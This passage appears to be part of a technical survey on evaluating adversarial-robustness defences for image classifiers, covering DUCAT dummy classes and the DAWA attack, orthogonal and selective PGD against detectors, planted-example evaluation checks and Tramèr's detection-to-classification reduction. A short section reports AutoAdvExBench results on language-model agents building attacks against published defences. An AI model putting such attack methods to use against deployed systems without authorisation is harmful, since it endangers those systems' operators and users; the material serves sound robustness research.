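which raises both the real output and the dummy of class t. It uses 1,000 steps in total, enough on CIFAR-10 for one untargeted run and one run at each of the nine wrong classes with 100 steps apiece. On CIFAR-100 the same number of steps can't cover 99 wrong classes at that length, and the paper doesn't explain how it picks the targets.

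This version may not be the strongest. The attacker needs only one of the target's two outputs to win, but the loss is split between them. The formula for α also still depends on the true class and its dummy, though neither affects which of the target's outputs is easier to raise. Targeting each of the 18 harmful outputs in a separate run might find more errors.

### Why the smoothing constant matters

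Yu and colleagues varied c from 0.1 to 100. Against PGD-AT with DUCAT, the attack was strongest at about 2 and gradually weakened above that. At 100, α is practically a hard switch. They say smoothing helps because a hard switch works on only one of the two outputs at a time and ignores how far apart they are.

The formula points to a more specific reason. The gradient of L, up to the rescaling factor, is

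(p(y) − α) ∇z(y) + (p(y + K) − (1 − α)) ∇z(y + K) + Σ p(i) ∇z(i),

summed over the outputs outside the pair. Each factor shows how strongly a step pushes that logit up or down. Suppose the rescaled probabilities are 0.66 on the real class, 0.24 on its dummy and 0.10 on all the wrong outputs together.

| Value of α | Push on the real class | Push on its dummy | Total push on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
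| 1, a hard switch | −0.34 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| 0.5, equal weights | +0.16 | −0.26 | +0.10 |
| 0.73 | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

With a hard switch, the attack raises the dummy while the real class leads, as ordinary cross-entropy does. Once the dummy leads, α becomes 0 and the attack raises the real class again. As a result, much of the attack only moves probability back and forth between the two. Equal weights instead raise whichever of the two is ahead. In this example, only values of α between 0.66 and 0.76 lower both.

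When the real class and its dummy are the two highest outputs, the loss tends to bring the gap between their raw logits to about 1/c, which is 0.5 at c = 2 and 0.01 at c = 100. At c = 100, the rescaling then multiplies every logit by about 100, so a wrong class that trails by only 0.1 ends up with almost no probability. The gradient therefore contains very little information about which wrong class to raise. This would explain why large values of c do worse, although Yu and colleagues didn't test it.

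The same algebra suggests a simpler attack. If α always equals the real class's share of the pair's probability, which is 0.73 in the example, the gradient is the same as that of

−log(p(y) + p(y + K)).

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the summed probabilities of a class and its dummy. Lindqvist's summing layer made this attack possible for PGD in 2021. The loss has no constant to tune, and it can't increase just because probability moves from a class to its dummy, so it seems at least a reasonable competitor to DAWA. Yu and colleagues write that attacking the combined output as a single entity is insufficient, but they report no experiment on it.

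### DUCAT against its own baselines

The table compares each kind of adversarial training with and without DUCAT, at a budget of 8/255. All the networks have 18 layers.

| Dataset and training | Clean, plain | Clean, DUCAT | Plain, AutoAttack | DUCAT, AutoAttack | DUCAT, multi-target DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93% | 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
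| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 56.56% | 70.71% | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.83% | 56.73% | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 58.53% | 72.29% | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In all six cases, DUCAT has higher clean accuracy than the model it was meant to improve, but its robust accuracy is 6.9 to 17.2 percentage points lower. For two of the three methods on CIFAR-100, DUCAT hardly improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack and lowered it by 11 to 14 points under DAWA.

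The columns use different attacks, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. A different attack might lower the plain networks' scores, but it would have to lower them by at least another 6.9 points to reverse any of the six results. That is unlikely for ordinary adversarial training, where strong attacks usually give similar scores. Yu and colleagues report that MIFPE, the nearest equivalent of DAWA for a network without dummies, does about as well as AutoAttack. A better attack could also lower the DAWA scores further.

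The DAWA paper is inconsistent about its main result. Its opening chart gives PGD-AT with DUCAT an accuracy of 26.42% under multi-target DAWA and 35.60% under the 100-step version, whereas its results table gives 29.52% and 32.01%. The AutoAttack score is 56.80% in the chart and 58.61% in the table. Different trained copies of the network could explain these differences, which the paper doesn't mention. In both the chart and the table, accuracy with DUCAT under DAWA is well below the 46.74% of plain PGD-AT.

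Wang and colleagues summarise the trade-off as the mean of clean and robust accuracy. When robust accuracy is measured with DAWA instead of AutoAttack, adding DUCAT to PGD-AT lowers this mean from 64.8% to 59.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the mean hardly changes for PGD-AT, from 40.8% to 40.6%, and rises from 42.0% to 43.3% for Consistency-AT. DUCAT therefore seems to exchange robustness for clean accuracy, losing more than it gains on CIFAR-10 and roughly as much as it gains on CIFAR-100. Someone who cares mainly about clean images might accept that exchange, but it doesn't break the trade-off, contrary to the DUCAT paper's title.

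Yu and colleagues didn't test DAWA on TRADES with DUCAT, on Tiny-ImageNet or on the larger networks. DAWA would probably lower the TRADES score less than the others, because DUCAT had barely raised it under AutoAttack. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained with DUCAT and a million synthetic images scored 92.60% on clean images and 62.74% under AutoAttack, but the 62.74% isn't reliable until someone repeats the test with an attack that includes the dummies.

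### Whether the pairing can stay secret

DAWA requires the mapping between classes and their dummies, which Wang and colleagues assume the attacker does not have. They argue that white-box access, as the field's early papers defined it, covers the architecture, parameters, gradients and training data, but not this mapping. Under that threat model, DAWA is not allowed, and the AutoAttack scores measure the robustness the paper set out to test.

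An attacker with the weights could probably work out the secret pairing of classes and dummies from clean images alone, although a CIFAR-10 network has 3,628,800 possible pairings even when the attacker knows which ten outputs are real. DUCAT's labels put a quarter of each clean image's probability on the dummy for its class, so the second-highest output on a clean picture of a truck should usually be the truck dummy. The attacker could run a hundred labelled images of each class through the network, average the probabilities and read off the pairs. This is an inference from the training labels, and neither paper tests it.

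Such an attacker needs only a copy of the network and never has to query the deployed system. A designer could remove the clue by labelling clean images entirely as the real class, but the network trained with those labels collapsed under AutoAttack.

An attacker without the weights has even less need for the pairing. The deployed system maps dummy classes to real ones before returning an answer, so a black-box attack that searches for a wrong answer already uses the correct success criterion.

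A targeted attack can also work without attacking a class and its dummy together. If the attacker pushes one wrong real class above every other output, the system gives that wrong answer wherever the dummies rank below it. Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran ten-step PGD against randomly chosen targets on CIFAR-10. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Training | Untargeted | Random real class | Random dummy class |
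|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.81% | 73.02% | – |
| PGD-AT with DUCAT | 65.10% | 70.23% | 70.77% |
| TRADES | 52.14% | 72.68% | – |
| TRADES with DUCAT | 52.66% | 73.63% | 73.32% |
| MART | 53.61% | 70.48% | – |
| MART with DUCAT | 58.42% | 73.87% | 72.89% |
| Consistency-AT | 53.20% | 74.26% | – |
| Consistency-AT with DUCAT | 66.83% | 72.41% | 72.80% |

They conclude that targeted attacks are less dangerous to DUCAT than untargeted ones. That holds for a single random target, but such an attack is weak against any network because most images are close to only one or two wrong classes. Under the targeted attack, adding DUCAT lowered PGD-AT's score from 73.02% to 70.23%, although it had raised accuracy on clean images by 5.9 points. The same reversal occurred with Consistency-AT, while DUCAT still helped TRADES and MART.

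Even before DAWA, these results hinted that AutoAttack overestimated robustness with DUCAT. A random-target attack lowered plain PGD-AT's clean accuracy by 9.9 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by 36.2, or 3.7 times as much. With DUCAT, the random-target attack lowered it by 18.6 points and AutoAttack by only 30.2, or 1.6 times as much. Multi-target DAWA lowered it by 59.3 points, which brings the ratio back up to 3.2. For Consistency-AT, the ratio is 3.9 without DUCAT, and with it 1.9 under AutoAttack and 3.4 under DAWA. MART doesn't show this pattern, and its scores also fell least under DAWA.

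A stronger version of the test would target each of the nine wrong classes in turn and count an image as broken if any attempt worked. It would stay within DUCAT's threat model if the attacker knows which outputs are real, and it would not require knowing the pairs. Wang and colleagues report results only for the single random target.

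## How defences that can reject are tested

An attack on paired dummy classes succeeds if the answer is wrong after the mapping. An attack on a classifier with a separate rejection test succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image and the test accepts it. Several published evaluations used attacks that met only one of these two conditions, and so overstated the defences' robustness.

### Why a sum of two losses can stall

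Let m be the logit of the true class minus the highest wrong logit, and let g be the detector's score, which is negative when the detector accepts the image. The attack succeeds when both numbers are negative. The usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum, such as

m + λg,

where the constant λ sets how much the detector counts. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, by Oliver Bryniarski and colleagues, names the typical failure "perturbation waste". The attack spends its budget on pushing one number far below zero while the other stays positive.

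Suppose the attacker can reach three images within the budget.

| Image | m | g | m + g | Larger of m and g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −6 | −5 | 1 | accepted, correct label |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | accepted, wrong label |
| C | −6 | 1 | −5 | 1 | rejected |

Only B is a successful attack, but A and C both have a lower sum. B has a lower sum than A only if the weight λ is below 0.27, and a lower sum than C only if λ is above 3.67, so minimising the sum gives a failed attack at every λ.

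Even when a suitable weight λ exists, the attacker has to search for it, and a value that works at the start of an attack may not work at the end. PGD doesn't need a weight to limit the size of the perturbation, because it clips the perturbation to the allowed size, but there is no equally simple way to clip an image to the region that a detector accepts.

### Better objectives

One remedy is to minimise the larger of m and g, which is the joint margin of the deployed rule. In the table, this selects B. Carlini and Wagner's combined function, which turns a detector into an extra class, has a similar effect. However, the gradient of the joint margin comes from only one of the two numbers at a time. A step that lowers one may raise the other, so the attack can alternate between lowering m and lowering g.

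Bryniarski and colleagues propose two other update rules, both for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label t. Their "selective" attack alternates between the two conditions:

- if the network's label is not yet t, take a step that lowers the classification loss L
- if the label is t, take a step that lowers g

The label alone determines which step to take, so the attacker doesn't need λ and the relative scale of the two losses doesn't matter. But if the gradients of L and g point in nearly opposite directions, each step still undoes the previous one.

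Their "orthogonal" attack alternates in the same way but first removes the conflicting part of the gradient. While the label is not yet t, the attack moves against

u = ∇L − [ (∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖² ] ∇g.

The vector u is at right angles to ∇g, the gradient of the detector's score, so a small enough step along u leaves that score almost unchanged. Once the classifier gives the input the target label t, the classifier's loss L and the detector's score g swap places in the formula for u.

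Suppose an image has two pixels, with ∇L = (2, 1) and ∇g = (−1, 0). A step of size α against ∇L lowers the classification loss by about 5α but raises the detector's score by 2α. The part of ∇L at right angles to ∇g is u = (0, 1), and a step of size α against u lowers the loss by only α but doesn't change the detector's score. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, u is zero and the method has no direction to follow. The usual ℓ∞ version of PGD takes the sign of each component of u, which can produce a step that is no longer exactly at right angles to ∇g.

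The team tested these attacks on four published detectors. The first was the honeypot defence. The second, Dense Layer Analysis, trains another classifier on the network's inner activations. The third, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, compares the network's predictions with those of a modified copy. The fourth uses statistics about neighbouring pixels taken from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. The team tested the fourth detector on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and the others on CIFAR-10.

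The table gives the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong label and got past the detector. The detector's threshold is chosen according to the share of clean images it wrongly rejects.

| Detector | Original evaluation, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01, 5% rejected | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01, 5% rejected | Selective, ε = 0.031, 50% rejected | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031, 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
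| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 62.8% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 86.5% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 88.6% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 62% |

At the usual budget of about 8/255 and with 5% of clean images rejected, every attack they ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks should be even easier. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct because the team replaced the original detector with a small neural network that used the same pixel statistics.

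Neither update rule is always better. At the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one against Dense Layer Analysis. An evaluator who had tried only the orthogonal attack would have overestimated that defence's robustness. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly.

Defenders can also use strong attacks in training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector itself adversarially, with the attacker altering the image and the defender adjusting the detector's weights.

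### Three detectors with adaptive evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences in 2020. Three were image detectors whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but each evaluation failed for a different reason.

The Odds Are Odd, by Kevin Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. If ŷ is the predicted class and i is any other class, the detector computes a score that is the sum of two parts:

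- the average of z(i) − z(ŷ) over noisy copies of the image
- z(ŷ) − z(i) on the image itself

The detector rejects the image if the sum is too high for any i. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop close to the decision boundary, where noise often changes the label and makes the noisy part of the sum large. PGD makes the network unusually confident, which makes the other part large. The detector catches both kinds of attack only because each leaves the image with an unusual margin.

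Tramèr and colleagues gave attacked images ordinary margins by using PGD to match each image's logits to those of a clean image from another class. The attacked images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% when it combined ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged the matching objective over noisy copies, the detector caught none. The paper that proposed the detector had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

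*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) independently broke the same detector. Its claimed detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 99%, with 1% of clean images rejected. The attack matches the target class's average logits on clean images and on noisy copies of those images. Even when the detector rejected 5% of clean images, it caught at most 2.2% of the attacked images at any of four noise levels.

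Tramèr and colleagues then tried to repair the defence by training a small neural network to detect attacked images from the same logits. Trained on images from the new attack, the detector caught 62.7% of them. When the attacker targeted the detector as well, the rate fell to 1.7%, and training repeatedly against such an attacker raised it only to 2.9%. These results are good evidence that logit statistics can't protect an ordinary network. They are weaker evidence about adversarially trained networks, since the researchers note that matching another image's logits is hard on those.

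*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, rejects an image if noise changes the network's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. To pass both tests, an attacked image must be neither too close to the decision boundary nor too far from it. The designers' adaptive attack added up four loss terms, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the classification term dominated the sum, so the other terms hardly affected the result.

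PGD at a budget of 0.1 succeeded on 8.5% of images with the cross-entropy loss but on more than 32% with the margin loss, a much wider gap than usual. The attack code omitted the step that takes the gradient's sign, so the attack barely changed the image whenever the network was confident.

Their own attack used PGD to find a confidently misclassified image, then searched the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both tests. It needed no combined loss. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images on either dataset.

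Xuwang Yin and colleagues train a separate detector for each class to recognise clean images of that class and reject perturbed images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class and the system rejects the image if that class's detector gives it a low score. An attack must therefore make the classifier pick a wrong class and get a high score from that class's detector. The designers' attack alternated between these two goals, but once the classifier was wrong, it raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, even if that detector was not for the class the classifier had picked. If the classifier picks "cat", raising the "dog" detector's score does not help the image get past the "cat" detector.

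Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class, made the classifier predict it by a small margin, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes, with 100 steps each. With 5% of clean images rejected, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In another version of the defence, where the highest detector score decides the class, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is below that of ordinary adversarial training. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered robust accuracy by only about one more point, so these figures are probably close to the true ones.

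### Planting an adversarial example

All these flaws came to light only after someone had built a stronger attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to detect a weak attack without having a better one. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and check whether the evaluation's own attack can find it:

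1. Take a clean test image and sample many slightly perturbed copies well inside the budget, plus one or more copies at its edge.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the clean image and the inner copies and one for the copies at the edge.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't.
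5. Run the original attack from the clean image and record whether it finds a point in the other class.

An attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and it needs 0.95 to pass. The evaluator also runs a random search with about as many queries as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to show anything.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the evaluator redraws the planted copies until the detector accepts them. But the detector might accept almost everything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignored it could still pass. In the inverted version, the evaluator therefore plants copies that the detector rejects and reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack must find an image that the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version.

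Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven failed. One failed evaluation was for a detector by Yang and colleagues that nobody had independently re-examined. It scored 0.26 on the regular version of the test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because its attack targeted only the classifier. A new attack that also imitated the inner features of a clean image scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

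The orthogonal and selective attacks broke the honeypot defence almost completely, but their score was not perfect, so an even stronger attack may exist.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. One flawed evaluation passed even though its attack steered images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the error. The test can't reveal this flaw because the altered network labels every clean image correctly.

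The planted example could also expose an attack whose objective is wrong for an extra-class design, provided the new last layer keeps the deployed rule. In a paired design such as DUCAT, replacing the 2K outputs with two ordinary ones would remove the dummies where such an attack gets stuck, so it could pass. The evaluator would instead need four outputs, one for each of two classes and one for each class's dummy. The clean image and its inner copies would belong to one class-dummy pair and the planted example to the other. An attack that stopped at the correct class's dummy would then get a low score, because that dummy maps to the correct class. In a network with a rejection output, an attack that moved towards ⊥ would fail in the same way.

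### What the standard benchmarks accept

RobustBench is not designed for systems that can reject inputs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack as successful if the highest class score afterwards belongs to a class other than the correct one. This definition allows only the real classes as answers. If a network's rejection output were submitted as one more class, every rejection an attacker forced would count as an error. Removing that output before the test would leave an ordinary classifier.

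The benchmark also requires that a model

- generally has non-zero gradients
- gives the same output every time for the same input
- doesn't run an optimisation loop to make a prediction

Many rejection methods break one of these rules. *The Odds Are Odd* relies on random noise, while the consistency test of Chen and colleagues runs PGD on every input. Croce and colleagues say that such defences need attacks made by hand for each case, and that they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test became available. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks defences against several kinds of perturbation at once, adopts the same three rules.

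Paired dummies fit these rules much better, provided that the submitted network merges each pair itself and outputs K scores.

Defences that can reject have no comparable public ranking. Their designers choose the attack, the rejection threshold and how to score rejections, so independent attacks are especially useful.

### AI agents as attackers

AI agents may increasingly build the attacks used to test these defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences without human help. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return attacked images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the attacked images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

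In the March 2025 version, the most successful agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked in four stages. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a suitable form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single-step attack worked on 13, and an iterative attack then broke 11. The agent often got stuck on steps with no usable derivative. It worked around one such step by writing a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

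In the conference version, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report the latest success rates on this benchmark. Their best combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. AI has improved greatly since then, so current agents would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devise new attack algorithms, which outperform earlier ones in tests on language models.

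In the March results, which include several detectors, no agent reduced accuracy on the honeypot defence, and the best attack on the detector of Hu and colleagues reduced accuracy from 49.1% to 36.4%. Human researchers had already broken both defences and published their methods. Giving agents the earlier attack papers did not significantly improve their overall success rate, which suggests that in early 2025 they struggled more with implementing attacks than with knowing what to try.

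Against BAARD, another detector, all six agent set-ups lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 1.3% or less. But a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the agents made the defence accept wrong labels or only made it reject inputs.

### A checklist for evaluators

- **Attack the deployed rule.** The attack should keep going when an image reaches its own dummy class or the rejection output, unless forcing a rejection is the goal. A planted example can show whether it does.
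- **Report wrong labels and forced rejections separately.** Give both at a stated threshold, together with the share of clean images rejected. Run a separate attack for each goal, because a search for wrong labels may miss easy rejections.
- **Target every wrong class.** This was part of the attack that reduced one of Yin and colleagues' detectors from 30% to 11%. With paired dummies, target both outputs of each wrong class.
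- **Compare with the same network without the defence.** Use an equally strong attack on both, and include an adversarially trained network if the defence uses adversarial training. Without that baseline, 37% robust accuracy can look like progress when ordinary adversarial training does better, and DUCAT's losses under DAWA would be easy to miss.

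## Whether rejecting is easier than classifying correctly

Detectors have no public ranking, so there is little to compare a new claim with. Tramèr illustrates the problem with two invented defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is an ordinary classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. The two claims are equivalent, apart from the computation involved, because rejecting is easier than classifying correctly by only a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Yet most researchers would have doubted A at once, since the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255 when the paper appeared. B sounds more modest because many of them thought it easier to detect an attacked image than to label it.

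### From a detector to a classifier

Let f be a detector, meaning a complete system that returns either a class or ⊥. Suppose that f is safe at distance ε on an image x with label y, so it labels x correctly and answers y or rejects everywhere within ε. Tramèr uses f to build a classifier g that never rejects:

1. Run f on the input x̂. If f gives a class, return that class.
2. If f rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input x′ that f accepts, and return f(x′).
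3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

Now suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If f gives a class on x̂, that class is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find a different input x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

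d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Therefore f must either output y or reject on x′, and it doesn't reject, so it outputs y. This means that if f is safe on an image at ε, g labels that image correctly at ε/2. The robust accuracy of g at ε/2 is therefore at least f's robust accuracy with rejection at ε. The clean accuracy of g is also at least as high as f's, since g outputs the same class as f whenever f doesn't reject.

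In a one-dimensional example, the clean input of class 1 is at 0 and that of class 2 is at 5. The detector answers 1 between −1 and 1, answers 2 between 4 and 6, and rejects everything else, including the end points. It is safe at ε = 4, because an attacker who starts at 0 can get no further than 4, which the detector rejects. If an attacker moves the input from 0 to 2, the new classifier searches everything from 0 to 4. The only accepted points in that range have label 1, so the classifier correctly answers 1.

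The same example shows that no construction could remove the factor of two. A detector that accepts only the points 0 and 5 is safe against every change smaller than 5, but no classifier can withstand changes of 2.5, because such a change can move either clean input to the point 2.5, which can have only one label.

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver who gets 010 or 110 knows there was an error, so the code detects up to two flipped bits. To correct the message, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, which is right only if no more than one bit flipped. Clean images correspond to codewords, attacked images to garbled messages, and rejecting an image to detecting an error without correcting it.

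### From a classifier to a detector

The converse turns a classifier g that is robust at ε/2 into a detector. The detector runs g on the input and searches within ε/2 for a point that g labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise, it returns g's label for the input.

Suppose g gives the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of an image x. The detector accepts x because no point that close has a different label. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result x̂ with label ŷ, then g labels every point within ε/2 of x̂ as ŷ. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so its label must be both y and ŷ. The two labels are therefore the same, and the accepted answer is correct.

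Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint, which doesn't exist under some metrics. If distance is the number of altered pixels and ε is 3, no image is within 1.5 pixels of both the original and a version with three altered pixels. The three-bit code fails in the same way. It corrects every error of up to 1.5 bits, which in practice means one bit, but it doesn't detect the three flipped bits that turn 000 into 111. Midpoints do exist under the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, as long as colour values can vary continuously.

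Unlike the first construction, the converse lowers clean accuracy. The detector rejects every clean image within ε/2 of the decision boundary, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. In the DUCAT experiments, the plain adversarially trained network had 82.92% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.90% at 4/255 and 46.74% at 8/255. If the AutoAttack figures are exact, the converse turns this network into a detector whose robust accuracy with rejection is 63.90% at 8/255, a gain of 17 points, but whose clean accuracy is also 63.90%, a loss of 19 points.

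CPR, the consistency test of Chen and colleagues, is a practical variant of this detector. It replaces the exhaustive search with a short PGD run over a smaller radius, and both the gain and the loss are smaller.

### How much the missing computation matters

Neither construction is a practical defence, because each prediction requires solving a hard optimisation problem through a neural network, either to find an accepted input near a rejected one or to prove that there is none. A sceptic could therefore say that the classifier g is too slow to matter, and that robustness is unsurprising in a classifier this slow.

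Tramèr answers that the construction needs no extra training data, because it leaves the trained detector unchanged and alters only how the system makes predictions. There is evidence that robust classifiers lack data more than computation. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that separating certain Gaussian distributions robustly takes more examples than ordinary classification, whatever the computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining errors come from failing to generalise to new ones. g gets its unlimited computation only at prediction time, which presumably helps less than having it during training. Since nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness, a claim that implies a very robust classifier should be as surprising if the classifier is slow as if it is fast.

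This step relies on the state of the field, which has since changed. The leading network on RobustBench trained on 300 million synthetic images. Such images are made by computation, so the line between data and computation is less clear than it was. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Their proof concerns generative tasks, not classification, and rests on several cryptographic assumptions. The result doesn't make Tramèr's slow classifier more plausible on CIFAR-10, but extra computation at prediction time can no longer be dismissed in general.

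The reduction extends some older results from classifiers to detectors. For certain tasks, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean error at most α must have robust error at least β at distance ε. A detector with the same clean error must then have robust risk with rejection at least β at distance 2ε, since a better one would give a classifier that violates the bound. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Results that show only that a robust classifier would take too long to find don't carry over, because a slow classifier doesn't contradict them.

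The proof also requires the attacker's budget to be defined by a metric. Adversarial patches, which let the attacker change one connected block of pixels as much as they like, don't meet this requirement. Two patches in different corners of an image don't add up to a single larger patch, so the triangle inequality fails and the proof doesn't apply.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors, comparing each claim at ε with the robust accuracy of a leading adversarially trained classifier at ε/2. When a paper reported only error rates, Tramèr used the pessimistic bound that adds false positives, false negatives and clean errors. The table gives ten of the sixteen comparisons and names each detector after its first author.

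| Dataset | Detector | Norm and ε | Claimed with rejection at ε | Classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse, 2017 | ℓ∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma, 2018 | ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin, 2020 | ℓ2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller, 2019 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram, 2021 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth, 2019 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
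| CIFAR-10 | Lee, 2018 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li, 2019 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks, 2017 | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Jha, 2019 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for their detector at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this detector would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors, all except those of Roth and Jha, implied a classifier better than any known, and none of the papers mentioned this.

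The gaps are probably larger than they look. The classifier scores come from single attacks, such as APGD-CE on CIFAR-10, so a full set of attacks might lower them. Most of the detector papers tested only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector, and Tramèr gives this as the main reason for the inflated claims.

Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST, and their claim there fails even without the theorem. Their ℓ2 budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which the detector ought to accept.

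Passing the check is no evidence that a detector works, because the theorem only exposes claims that are too good for the state of the art, and the accuracy claimed for a worthless detector can easily be lower than that. *The Odds Are Odd* claimed 66% at 8/255 for Roth's detector, well below the 79% that classifiers reached at 4/255, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken the detector completely. The outlier class of Grosse and colleagues exceeded its benchmark by only four points, and Carlini and Wagner had broken it too, though under a different norm.

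### Certified results

Weak attacks can't inflate certified scores, so these scores give a cleaner test of the factor of two. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues had 39% without rejection at 4/255. At twice those budgets, the detector had 32% at 16/255 and the classifier had 33% at 8/255.

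The theorem matters less for certification, as Tramèr acknowledges. Unlimited computation clearly helps there, because a slow enough program could check every point within the perturbation budget. The match is also between two pairs of scores from different teams, so some of its closeness may be luck. Even so, the certified detector, which runs at a practical speed, did about as well as one built from the certified classifier by exhaustive search.

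### The check with today's classifiers

The leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, which makes it the natural comparison for detectors at 16/255. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the network has at most 73.71% at any larger budget. That bound is enough to recheck two of the old claims. Lee's detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and Li's implies one with 80% at 13/255. Both classifiers would still beat the leading network, despite several years of progress since those claims.

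A detector's accuracy at the usual 8/255 should be compared with the current leading classifier's accuracy at 4/255, which must lie between its accuracy at 8/255 (73.71%) and its clean accuracy (93.68%). A claimed detector accuracy above 93.68% would therefore imply a better classifier than the current leader, while one below 73.71% would not. Judging a claim between those figures requires running the attack on the leading classifier at 4/255.

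Existing detectors are far from what the theorem allows. Applying the converse to the leading network gives a slow detector whose robust accuracy with rejection is 73.71% at 16/255. The best detector in the tests by Chen and colleagues, which used much smaller networks, reached 21.9% at that budget.

### No factor of two for paired dummy classes

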